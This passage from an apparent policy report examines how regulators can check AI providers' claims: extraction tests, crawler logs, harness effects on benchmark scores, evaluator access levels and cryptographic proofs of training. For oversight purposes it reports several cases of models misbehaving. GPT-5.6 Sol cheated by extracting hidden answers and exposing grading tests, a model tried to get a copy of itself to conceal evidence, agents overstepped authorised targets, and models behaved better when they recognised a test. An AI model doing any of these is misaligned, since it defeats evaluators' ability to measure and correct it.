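Extraction is a more direct test. The tester gives the model the opening of a passage and checks whether the model continues it word for word. A long match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Even if a model had a 50% chance of guessing each token correctly, it would complete a 50-token passage by luck only about once in a quadrillion attempts (0.5⁵⁰). The tester doesn't need the model's token probabilities or a reference model, and a judge can understand the result without statistics.

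Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) report the best results for closed models in *Extracting Books from Production Language Models*. They prompted four commercial models from 2025 to continue the first *Harry Potter* novel. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced 77% and 70% of it nearly word for word, with no attempt to bypass their safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced about 96% after the team bypassed its safeguards, while GPT-4.1 stopped after 4%.

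Failure to extract a text from a model is weak evidence that the model was not trained on it. Cooper and others reported in 2025 that even the largest open-weight models they tested had not memorised most books, although Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost entirely. Banaei and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models reproduced text more often the more copies of it their training data contained. Extraction is therefore more likely to succeed with famous works, as is membership inference.

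Even a successful extraction does not show where the model got the passage. The model may have learned it from quotations in reviews or from a pirated copy on someone else's site. If the product can search the web, it may have looked the passage up just before answering, so testers have to switch search off. Providers can also block extraction. The copyright chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025) commits signatories to safeguards against reproducing protected training content. A company that keeps this commitment protects authors from copying, but it also removes the easiest evidence that it trained on their work.

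A court has accepted a model's outputs as evidence that it memorised training material. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, the German music rights society. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of nine German songs in response to simple prompts, and the court concluded that the models had memorised them.

### Planted texts

Authors can also plant evidence in advance. An author writes 1,000 random sentences that exist nowhere else, picks one by lot and hides it in her web pages. When a new model appears, she measures the probability it assigns to each sentence. Because the planted sentence was picked by chance, it would rank first only 1 time in 1,000 if the model had not been trained on it, so the test has a known false positive rate.

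However, a planted sentence that appears only once in the training data barely affects the model. Meeus and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, put such sentences into books and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on them. They could not detect medium-length sentences even after 100 repetitions. Longer sentences repeated many more times scored higher than unplanted ones about three times out of four, which is far from proof. An author can plant several different sentences and combine the results, but developers routinely remove repeated text and gibberish before training, which would also remove many planted sentences.

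Planting a hidden sentence can also detect only later copying, so it can't help a novelist whose book a developer copied in 2022. And if another site copies an author's page along with the hidden sentence, a positive result shows that the text reached the model but not that the developer's crawler visited the author's site.

### Crawler logs

A publisher can find another kind of evidence in its own web server logs, which record the time of each request, the page requested, the visitor's internet address and the name the visitor gives. The publisher can search the logs for GPTBot, one of OpenAI's crawlers, and compare the visitor's address with the ranges that OpenAI publishes, because anyone can use a crawler's name.

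If a newspaper blocked GPTBot on 1 March and its log shows GPTBot fetching 4,000 articles in April, that is good evidence that OpenAI ignored the block. The log also shows when the articles were fetched and from which site, which no test on the model can show. The newspaper could have altered its log, but the AI Office can ask OpenAI for the crawler's records and compare the two.

Logs have three main blind spots:

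- A visit does not prove training. Google lets publishers refuse AI training through an entry called Google-Extended, but its ordinary crawlers collect the pages, so a log can't distinguish a visit for search from a visit for training.
- The absence of a visit does not rule out training, since the developer may have got the text from Common Crawl or from a site that copied it.
- A crawler can hide behind a false name and an unfamiliar address.

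Publishers' options depend heavily on what companies reveal about their crawlers. Under Measure 1.3 of the copyright chapter, signatories commit to using crawlers that obey robots.txt, the file that sets out which pages of a website crawlers may visit. Measure 1.3(4) commits them to publishing information about their crawlers, how these treat robots.txt, and what else the company does to respect opt-outs. They must also offer automatic notice of changes, for example through a web feed. COMMUNIA (2025), which campaigns for the public domain, had complained that the third draft replaced public disclosure with a milder promise of "reasonable measures", but the final text restored the disclosure commitment.

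The AI Office explained these commitments to signatories on 17 July 2026, at the fourth meeting of the taskforce where they discuss the code. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, the Office expects companies to publish the information, including any measures they use beyond robots.txt. Digital Magazin, which dates the Office's report on the meeting to 3 August, presents the automatic notices as new, but they have been in the code since 2025.

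Measure 1.3(4) does not mention crawlers' IP addresses, which publishers need to tell a real crawler from an impostor. It also doesn't require companies to keep old versions of the information online, which would help publishers because a model released in 2026 may have been trained on pages that a crawler collected years earlier.

Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026) criticizes crawlers for ignoring robots.txt and supports common rules for identifying bots, with safeguards to stop deceptive operators from using those rules to get around a block. A publisher that finds a breach in its logs can file a complaint under Measure 1.5, which requires signatories to act on "sufficiently precise and adequately substantiated" complaints within a reasonable time. A log with dates and addresses should meet that standard more easily than the result of a membership test.

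A new opt-out may make logs less useful. InfoCom's *Εκπαίδευση AI* (2026) reported in November that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic have promised to recognise one standard signal with which a website can refuse AI training. Anthropic has begun to apply it, OpenAI plans to start within months, Microsoft will start on 1 February 2027 and Google plans to follow during that year. The signal will spare publishers from writing a separate instruction for every crawler. But it covers only future training, and crawlers may still visit, so a visit after the opt-out would not be evidence of a breach. Publishers would have to rely on the company's account of what it did with the page.

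Opt-outs attached to a website also don't cover copies of the same text elsewhere. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) mentions a nearly complete study of an EU registry of opt-outs. The registry would use digital fingerprints, which identify a work by its content wherever it appears. Providers could check their datasets against the registry before training, and an auditor could repeat the check afterwards.

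### Looking at the data itself

Lawsuits have revealed more about training data than outside tests have. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case brought by authors in California, evidence that Anthropic had to hand over showed that it had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books and had also bought and scanned printed ones. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use under US law, but that keeping pirated copies for a permanent library was not. Anthropic later agreed to settle the case for $1.5 billion. A membership test could not have uncovered the piracy, because it gives the same result for a bought copy of a novel and a pirated one.

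Inspection is slow and expensive. After *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft, OpenAI let the newspaper's lawyers search its training data on computers it had set up for the purpose. In November 2024 the lawyers told the court that they and their experts had spent over 150 hours searching, and that OpenAI engineers had erased some of their results, apparently by accident. A small publisher could not afford such a search. Inspectors also have to trust that the data they see is the data the company trained on, unless the company made a cryptographic record of the dataset when it trained the model.

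European claimants have a narrower route. Under Article 6 of the EU's Intellectual Property Rights Enforcement Directive, a court can order a defendant to produce evidence if the claimant has already presented reasonably available evidence in support of the claim. Outside tests are most useful at this stage, because a chapter recited by the model or a log of forbidden crawler visits can persuade a judge to order the company to produce its records, even if it doesn't settle the case. Article 8 of the directive lets courts order disclosure of where infringing goods came from, and the template's explanatory notice refers rightsholders to it.

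The European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* calls for courts to presume that a provider used protected works if it has not fully met the resolution's transparency duties. The provider would then have to show otherwise. It makes sense to put the burden on the provider, which can search its own data far more easily than a publisher can test the model from outside. But the duties include an itemised list of works, which hardly any provider could supply, so the presumption would apply to nearly every model. Tying the presumption to the existing template for training-data summaries would be fairer, because a provider could avoid it by publishing a complete summary.

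The Commission consulted on several of these ideas until 3 November 2026. Slaughter and May's *EU Consults On Copyright Landscape In The Age Of Generative AI* (2026) lists compulsory record-keeping, independent audits, disclosure in court and the presumption among the options, and stresses that the Commission has endorsed none of them. MLex's *Copyright-AI licensing, remuneration, deepfakes, online piracy open for input in EU* (2026) reports that a legislative proposal could follow in early 2027.

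Another option is for providers to answer rightsholders' questions in confidence instead of publishing the top 10% of domains. A regional newspaper outside the top 10% could then find out whether a provider had used its site, but researchers would lose the only list of websites that the template gives them. The Commission could avoid this trade-off by keeping the public list and requiring providers to answer confidential questions about every domain not on it.

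## Testing capabilities and safety: company results and outside results

Capability claims should be easier for outsiders to check than claims about training data or electricity use, because anyone who can use a model can test what it can do. But a company and an outside tester often get different scores for the same model, even when both are honest, because they set up the test differently.

### What moves a score

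A harness is the program that gives a model the test questions, collects its answers and controls how much of the earlier conversation it can see. Bigio and Sanders point out in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that a score also measures "less visible choices" about settings, harness and prompts.

Tools can affect a model's score because a model that can run code may write a program to solve a problem it would otherwise get wrong. Thinking time can also affect the score. On one set-up described below, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at the "low" reasoning setting and 62.7% at the highest. A task's wording can change a model's behaviour as well as its score. METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves), believes the exact phrasing affects how often a model cheats.

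The version of the model that is tested matters most when the test is for dangerous abilities, because a tester who has only the public version may mistake a refusal for an inability. The model may also change between the test and the release.

Benchmark scores rise when questions are contaminated, meaning that they appeared in the model's training data. Suppose a model can answer 60% of questions it has never seen, and 20 of a benchmark's 100 questions were in its training data with their answers. It will get those 20 right, plus 48 of the other 80, and score 68%. An outsider who runs the same benchmark will also get 68%, so repeating the test doesn't reveal the contamination, but using private questions reduces it.

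An unchanged model can get a different score from the same tester. In January 2026 METR (2026) moved its main measurement to a larger set of tasks and new software. Its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, scores a model by how few moves it needs compared with people, so a model that solves a game slowly loses points. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses on the same games, which the foundation doesn't fully publish:

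| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Under the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter uses two features that OpenAI designed. One keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and the other summarises conversations that exceed the model's context window. Astra did better with these features and no extra reasoning than it did without them at the highest reasoning setting.

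OpenAI had described the cause in July, after its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. The official harness deleted the model's reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When Bigio and Sanders changed both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

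ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score because they measure different things. The standard harness compares models under identical, minimal conditions, while the adapter measures how well a model does with the features its provider built for it. Readers can easily confuse the two. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated comparison, which TNW had also printed, of 99.9% for Astra with 7.8% for Sol to scores from different harnesses. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

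ARC Prize measured both of Astra's scores, so the 37-point gap isn't due to a difference in who ran the test. A regulator assessing risk should give more weight to the higher score, because ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex already use the two settings, and a person misusing the model would benefit from them too.

The case also raises a problem for safety tests. OpenAI had a commercial reason to investigate a low score on a famous benchmark. But when a test measures whether a model can help make a biological weapon, a low score suits the provider, and its staff have less reason to look for a setting that would triple it. An outside tester using the same plain harness would also get a low score, and the AI Office might take the matching scores as confirmation. The AI Office should therefore ask both testers which features they switched on before it compares their results.

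### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR defines a model's time horizon as the time skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) tried to measure it for GPT-5.6 Sol before the model's release in June 2026, but Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it included code in its intermediate submissions to expose the hidden tests used for grading.

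The result depends almost entirely on how METR counts those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

The estimates differ so much because they depend on how METR counts cheating. Suppose a model attempts eight tasks that would each take a person 40 hours. It solves two without cheating, cheats on four and fails two. If cheating counts as failure, the model's success rate is 25% and its time horizon is below 40 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 75% and the horizon is above 40 hours. If METR discards the four cheating attempts, the rate is 50%, but it rests on only four tasks. When METR discarded Sol's cheating attempts, the interval for its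 time horizon extended past five years of full-time work because several of the most informative long tasks had no data left.

Each rule can be defended. Counting cheating as failure probably understates ability, since the model might have solved some tasks honestly if it had found no shortcut. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do, although finding the shortcut can take skill. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the lowest figure would put Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos.

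METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so its conclusion depended partly on the company's own results.

As an independent evaluator, METR had no reason to favour a convenient number, but its independence didn't settle how to count attempts that involved cheating. OpenAI would have faced the same choice with the same data. If a provider reports a single time horizon in its Model Report, the AI Office should ask how many attempts involved cheating and how the provider counted them. The cheating may matter more than the time horizon to a regulator worried about loss of control.

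METR has since revised its tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new AI tests, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Open-ended tasks have fewer hidden answers for a model to steal, but a person has to grade them, and graders can disagree.

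### What each level of access can establish

Many disagreements between testers come down to what the provider let them touch. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, sort access by how far a tester can see into the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, develop the scheme further. Together the two papers support this summary:

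| Access | What the tester can do | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | send inputs and read outputs, sometimes with the chain of thought or a version that doesn't refuse | that the model has an ability it displayed | that the model lacks an ability it didn't display |
| Grey-box | see some internals, such as the probability of each token, and retrain the model on the tester's own data | more precise scores, and abilities that retraining brings out | faults in parts the tester can't inspect |
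| White-box | read and change all internal activations, and control how retraining works | the most reliable estimate of hidden abilities, including some backdoors | how people will use the model and what harm will follow |

A backdoor is a hidden trigger, such as a particular phrase, that makes a model behave differently. A tester who can only send inputs would have to guess the trigger. A tester with access to gradients, which show how strongly each part of an input affects the output, has a much better chance of finding it.

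Grey-box access also greatly reduces the number of attempts a tester needs. Suppose a model picks the correct answer to a multiple-choice question about viruses 70% of the time. A black-box tester who asks 100 times gets an estimate with a standard error of about 4.6 points, and would need about 2,100 attempts to cut that to one point. A tester who can see the token probabilities can read the 70% from a single attempt. The advantage is greatest for rare behaviour, which a tester who can only count answers may miss.

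Tlaie and Farrell's comparison of black-box testing to doing biology without a microscope is fair for negative results but understates what positive results can show. A black-box tester who sees a model write working malware doesn't need to examine the model's internals to know that it can.

Deeper access makes leaks more damaging. Charnock and colleagues cite research that used token probabilities to reconstruct details of a model's architecture. Providers can reduce the risk by letting testers analyze a model that stays on the provider's servers. Tlaie and Farrell call this "de facto white-box" access, and it gives testers most of the benefits of having the weights without giving them a copy.

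Charnock and colleagues treat information and time as separate kinds of access, neither of which can fully make up for a lack of the other. A tester who has read the entire training set will still struggle to find a backdoor if they can only use a chat window. Testers with three weeks or less can seldom design new tests or rerun failed ones, so extra documents help them little.

The paper combines these elements into three levels. AL1 is black-box access with minimal information and might suit a minor update. AL2 adds grey-box access and substantial information for a clear jump in ability. AL3 provides white-box access and comprehensive information for a step change, or when the decision to release depends on the result. Charnock and colleagues match the levels to the three phrases the code uses for "appropriate" access (best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative processes),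 though this is their own interpretation. Several contributors to the two papers work for organisations that campaign for stronger oversight, but a provider that disagrees with the match would still have to explain what else the three phrases mean.

On this scale, OpenAI gave METR generous black-box access to GPT-5.6 Sol. METR could use the final model and a version without guardrails, read the raw chain of thought, and see OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire. Reading the model's reasoning let METR catch the cheating, but METR wrote that it could not settle some of its deeper concerns without access to internal systems.

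### What outside testers have added

Recent outside assessments have differed enormously in depth:

| Assessor | Subject | Access | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research | Claude Sonnet 4.5, before release | limited testing | less than a week |
| METR and another non-profit's researcher | OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face | work on site at OpenAI | six days on site |
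| METR | AI-assisted research at Anthropic | internal data and staff interviews | about 11 weeks |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment tests | work on site | six weeks planned |
| Apollo Research | risk that OpenAI's models subvert control | selected models, training data, monitoring records | four months planned |

Apollo Research and Transluce are research organisations that test AI models. Although the AI Security Institute is a government body, it got no more time with Claude Sonnet 4.5 than Apollo did. Both had far less than the 20 business days the code treats as appropriate for most tests. Testers can find an obvious weakness in a week, but that is too little time to support a claim that the model has none.

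The most informative outside work has examined a company's reasoning as well as its scores. The best example is METR's series of reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. In 2025 Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of a report, and METR asked for further evidence. According to METR, both the report and the review went through several revisions as a result, so the review improved the report before its release.

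In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work and found that it generally presented the evidence clearly, with some exceptions. Two months later, METR (2026) judged that a separate Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development.

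In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in November 2026, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A regulator who saw only Anthropic's report would have missed that possibility. No benchmark score would have revealed it either, because the disagreement was about whether the evidence met a threshold that Anthropic had set.

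METR published a wider assessment on the same day. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to AI. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, wrote that many of the conclusions matched his own. METR used Anthropic's data, so his agreement makes a distorted interpretation less likely but doesn't rule out errors in the data.

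Other company results still lack that kind of check. The Hugging Face break-in prompted OpenAI to build a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. The improvement is probably real, but the strength of the 0% result depends on the number of cases. A model that overstepped 5% of the time would still have about an 8% chance of passing 50 cases in a row (0.95⁵⁰). If OpenAI shared the test, an outside evaluator could run more cases and vary the wording.

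Large investigations can also produce more material than a few people can read. The outside team that examined the Hugging Face break-in initially had two days on site, later extended to six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The team acknowledged in its report that it had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement is "significantly worse" than that of human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

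### Models that recognise a test

A model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. This problem affects both company and outside tests, and deeper access and more time don't fully solve it.

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it detects a test, but otherwise misbehaves in 10% of cases. If it detects 80% of tests, a company and an outside evaluator could both report misbehaviour in only 2% of cases, one-fifth of the rate in ordinary use.

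METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment. Apollo was similarly concerned that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rate of deception might have come from the model knowing it was in a test. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), joint work by Apollo and OpenAI has shown that awareness of evaluation and oversight affects how models act.

Training can unintentionally make this worse. If companies train a model on situations that resemble the tests, it may learn to behave well only in those situations. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to game the published alignment benchmarks. She also thinks that talk of "verifying" safety claims is premature, because companies seldom make claims precise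 enough to verify.

METR found Sol's open misbehaviour partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch something worse. OpenAI had also told METR about internal incidents, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would want to know whether it had improved or had only learned to hide its misbehaviour.

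Testers can look for evidence outside the test. The provider's monitoring of its staff's everyday use of a model records behaviour that nobody staged, and earlier versions saved during training can show when an unwanted behaviour appeared or disappeared. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI will examine both. An outsider with only the finished model can examine neither, so the provider's records are necessary for this question, and the outsider's role is to check them.

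### Dependence on the provider

An evaluator who works inside a company gets more access but also depends more on the company. METR is unusually independent financially. It is funded by donations, takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from the staff of the leading developers. However, it uses "significant free tokens" from the companies to run their models for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations. Free use during a test is harmless, since a provider has to supply the model anyway. Free use for other research is a benefit the provider could withdraw, and the AI Office should ask how much it is worth.

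METR also earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the AI Office on assessing loss-of-control risks. This gives the Office good technical help, but if METR later tested a model for a provider, the Office would be judging its own adviser's work.

The provider's control over publication is a more serious limit. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. They had an informal understanding that the review would cover only confidential information, and METR says the review changed no conclusions. METR also acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public facts, so the public should not treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". Disclosing this makes METR's account more credible, but a less scrupulous evaluator might leave out the same weakness.

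Anthropic's terms for the later assessment were better in one respect, because METR had the right to say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR used that right in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Readers therefore know that METR saw strong evidence but can't judge it themselves, and nobody else can verify the main finding, an outside measurement.

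OpenAI announced its own scheme with Apollo, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November 2026. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors get access to some of the same internal resources as OpenAI's researchers, including source code, training data and monitoring systems. Goodfire's work is the least like an audit because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish findings.

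Critics said this falls short of the "employee-like access" Sam Altman had promised in September. Apollo's assessors may talk freely only to staff OpenAI has approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors cannot read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, says the company also has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate.

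The approved list matters because employees often know which test was rushed or which result surprised people. A worried engineer who isn't on the list would have to let Apollo tell OpenAI before discussing anything substantive with Apollo, and few would agree to that.

Apollo's publication terms, quoted at length in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, are more favourable. OpenAI may ask Apollo to cut confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what it learned from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so publicly, which would give the AI Office a reason to ask questions.

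Outside evaluators also have limited capacity. Anthropic gave six METR researchers employee-level access in October. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and that such a team will spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. He may be right about a full audit, though six people can still check a handful of important claims. METR lacks capacity even for its regular public measurements, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that some models will get a time-horizon figure late and others never.

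The AI Office could reduce the publication problem without settling the terms of these contracts. When an outside review of a model on the EU market contains redactions, the Office could use Article 91 to request the full version from the provider in confidence, along with the internal evidence the evaluator relied on. It could then judge whether the redacted evidence supports the published conclusion, which neither the public nor other evaluators can do.

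## Cryptographic and hardware proofs of training and testing

Anyone who reads a redacted review has to trust the people who saw the full version. Cryptographers and hardware designers are developing ways for a provider to produce evidence that others can check without seeing the weights or the data. The check that needs the least computation takes minutes on an ordinary computer, but those that need the most are still impractical for any large model.

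### What a hash ties together

The Model Documentation Form already covers the simplest case in a field called "model authenticity". The European Commission's examples of what to enter are a secure hash if the provider distributes the model's files, or a web address if it sells access to a service. Providers need to supply either only "where available".

The web address is almost useless as evidence, because a provider can replace the model behind it without making the entry incorrect. Closed providers could enter a hash too. Nobody can recover the weights from a hash, so entering one reveals no secrets. If the Commission later obtained the weights for an evaluation, it could use the hash to check that they were the documented ones.

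Providers often serve a model in several versions, such as one at full precision and one compressed to 8 bits to run faster. Because a hash covers only one file, each version has its own. A provider would have to list them all, and the list still wouldn't show which version answered a particular customer. Downstream providers don't receive this field, although those that download open weights could use the hash to check whether someone had tampered with the file in transit.

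Providers can hash other records as well. If a company gave the AI Office the hash of its dataset list on the day training ended, it could not quietly swap the list two years later. Hashing takes almost no effort and does not reveal the list, but the original list could still have been false.

### Replaying part of a training run

Jia and colleagues proposed a way to check the training itself in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). They mainly wanted to help developers prove ownership of a stolen model, but a regulator could use the same procedure:

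1. During training, the developer regularly saves the weights (a checkpoint) and records the data and settings it used between one checkpoint and the next.
2. The verifier picks some of these intervals at random.
3. For each one, the verifier loads the first checkpoint and repeats the training on the recorded data.
4. If the result is close enough to the next checkpoint, the interval passes.

Random sampling can detect large frauds with few checks. If a developer invented 10% of the intervals, a verifier who replayed 44 of them would have a 99% chance of finding at least one fake (1 − 0.9⁴⁴). If the developer hid something in only 1% of the intervals, the same 44 checks would have a 36% chance of finding it, and the verifier would need 459 checks to reach 99%.

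Replaying even a sample of a large model's training run takes a lot of compute. If a run of 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations is divided into 1,000 intervals, replaying 44 of them takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 39 days on 1,000 modern chips at 35% utilisation. The verifier also needs the weights and the training data, so this method doesn't protect the provider's secrets unless the verifier works inside the provider's data centre.

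The weak point is that the verifier has to tolerate small differences between the replay and the training record. Chips round numbers slightly differently from run to run, so even an honest replay never matches exactly. A forger can try to exploit that tolerance by building a false record that leads to nearly the same weights. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) explains that a successful forgery would imply that a model was both trained and not trained on the same examples. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) cites research that found "systemic vulnerabilities" in proof-of-learning and treats a version that can withstand deliberate attacks as unfinished work.

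### Signed compute logs

The compute figure on the form depends on job logs, which a provider could edit before handing them over. If a log is digitally signed, anyone can use the signer's public key to check whether it has changed since it was signed.

The value of a signature as evidence depends on who signs. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) dismisses signed receipts for chatbot replies because each is "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect". The same objection applies to a provider that signs its own job logs. A signature from the cloud company that rents out the chips, or from a key sealed inside each chip, would be much better evidence.

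*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) combines logs with replay of training. The log would contain snapshots of the weights, and the developer would have to supply a record of the training that produced each one. If the verifier could reliably detect fake records, the developer would have to reveal the true data and settings of every large run in the log. The paper rules out repeating the whole run, partly because developers would refuse to hand over their data and weights.

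Valid signatures don't show that a provider has handed over every log. Suppose a provider trains a model on 10,000 chips with 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations and hands over the logs from only 8,000 of them. The logs would add up to 0.96 × 10²⁵ operations, just below the threshold at which the Act presumes systemic risk, and every signature would be valid. To catch this, the AI Office would need independent evidence of how many chips were used, such as the cloud company's invoices or the data centre's electricity bill.

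### Proving which data went in

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines "Proof-of-Training-Data" as any procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier which data produced a set of weights. It adds two checks to the replay method.

In the first check, the developer commits in advance to the run's random seed, the number from which software generates all its supposedly random choices. This prevents the developer from trying many seeds until one suits a forgery. The second check relies on the fact that a model briefly fits the texts it has just seen better than it fits other texts. This effect fades, so outsiders struggle to detect it with statistical tests on a finished model, but a verifier with checkpoints can look for it soon after the training step. In experiments, Choi and colleagues caught every attack then known from the proof-of-learning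 literature.

Proving that a developer used no other data is much harder. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust to license training data, describes the obvious way around the check, which is to train first on a private scraped dataset and start the record only when training on the trust's data begins. If the committed seed also determines the starting weights, the verifier can regenerate them and confirm that the record begins with an untrained model.

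The developer could still train a second model on the forbidden data and use that model's output as training text, and the record would then contain only the output. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* lists proving that a dataset was not used as an open problem. It adds that proofs of training data don't suit reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. This weakness is growing because developers now put much more of their effort into reinforcement learning.

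### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The provider first commits to its weights, which is like publishing a hash of them but also lets the provider prove facts about them. It then runs a computation and produces a proof that the committed weights gave the stated result. The proof takes a long time to make but little time to check.

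Nobody can yet produce a cryptographic proof of a large model's entire training. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares published proving times. Kaizen, the earlier system that handled the largest network, needed 882 seconds to prove one training step for an image model with 10.1 million parameters. At that rate, proving ten thousand steps would take 102 days, and a language model with 300 billion parameters is about 30,000 times larger. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) limits the task to fine-tuning and ties the proof to records of where the data came from.

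Liang and colleagues' method lets a provider prove a model's test result. The auditor chooses a measure, such as how well the model predicts text, and a range of acceptable values. The auditor picks the test texts only after the provider has committed to the weights. The provider then runs the model on those texts and proves the resulting value.

This order prevents the provider from tuning the model to the test after seeing it. It doesn't help if the auditor picks public texts that were already in the training data, so the auditor has to write new ones. The system's name, which stands for "proof of training", is also misleading, because the proof contains nothing about how the provider trained the model. Liang and colleagues warn against treating a certificate as a broader guarantee of a model's safety or origin.

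Other systems prove that a particular model gave a particular reply, which is enough to prove a benchmark score one answer at a time. On 2 November 2026 Anthropic released the most ambitious of these, FlashProve, which it built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, presents a rival that handles longer texts:

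| System | What it proves | Largest model | Published cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | one training step | 10.1 million parameters | 882 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | a score on texts the auditor chose | 13 billion | 131 seconds for 512 tokens |
| Sable | a whole reply | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
| FlashProve | a reply, by default one token of it | 400 billion, about 17 billion active per token | about 110 tokens per second |

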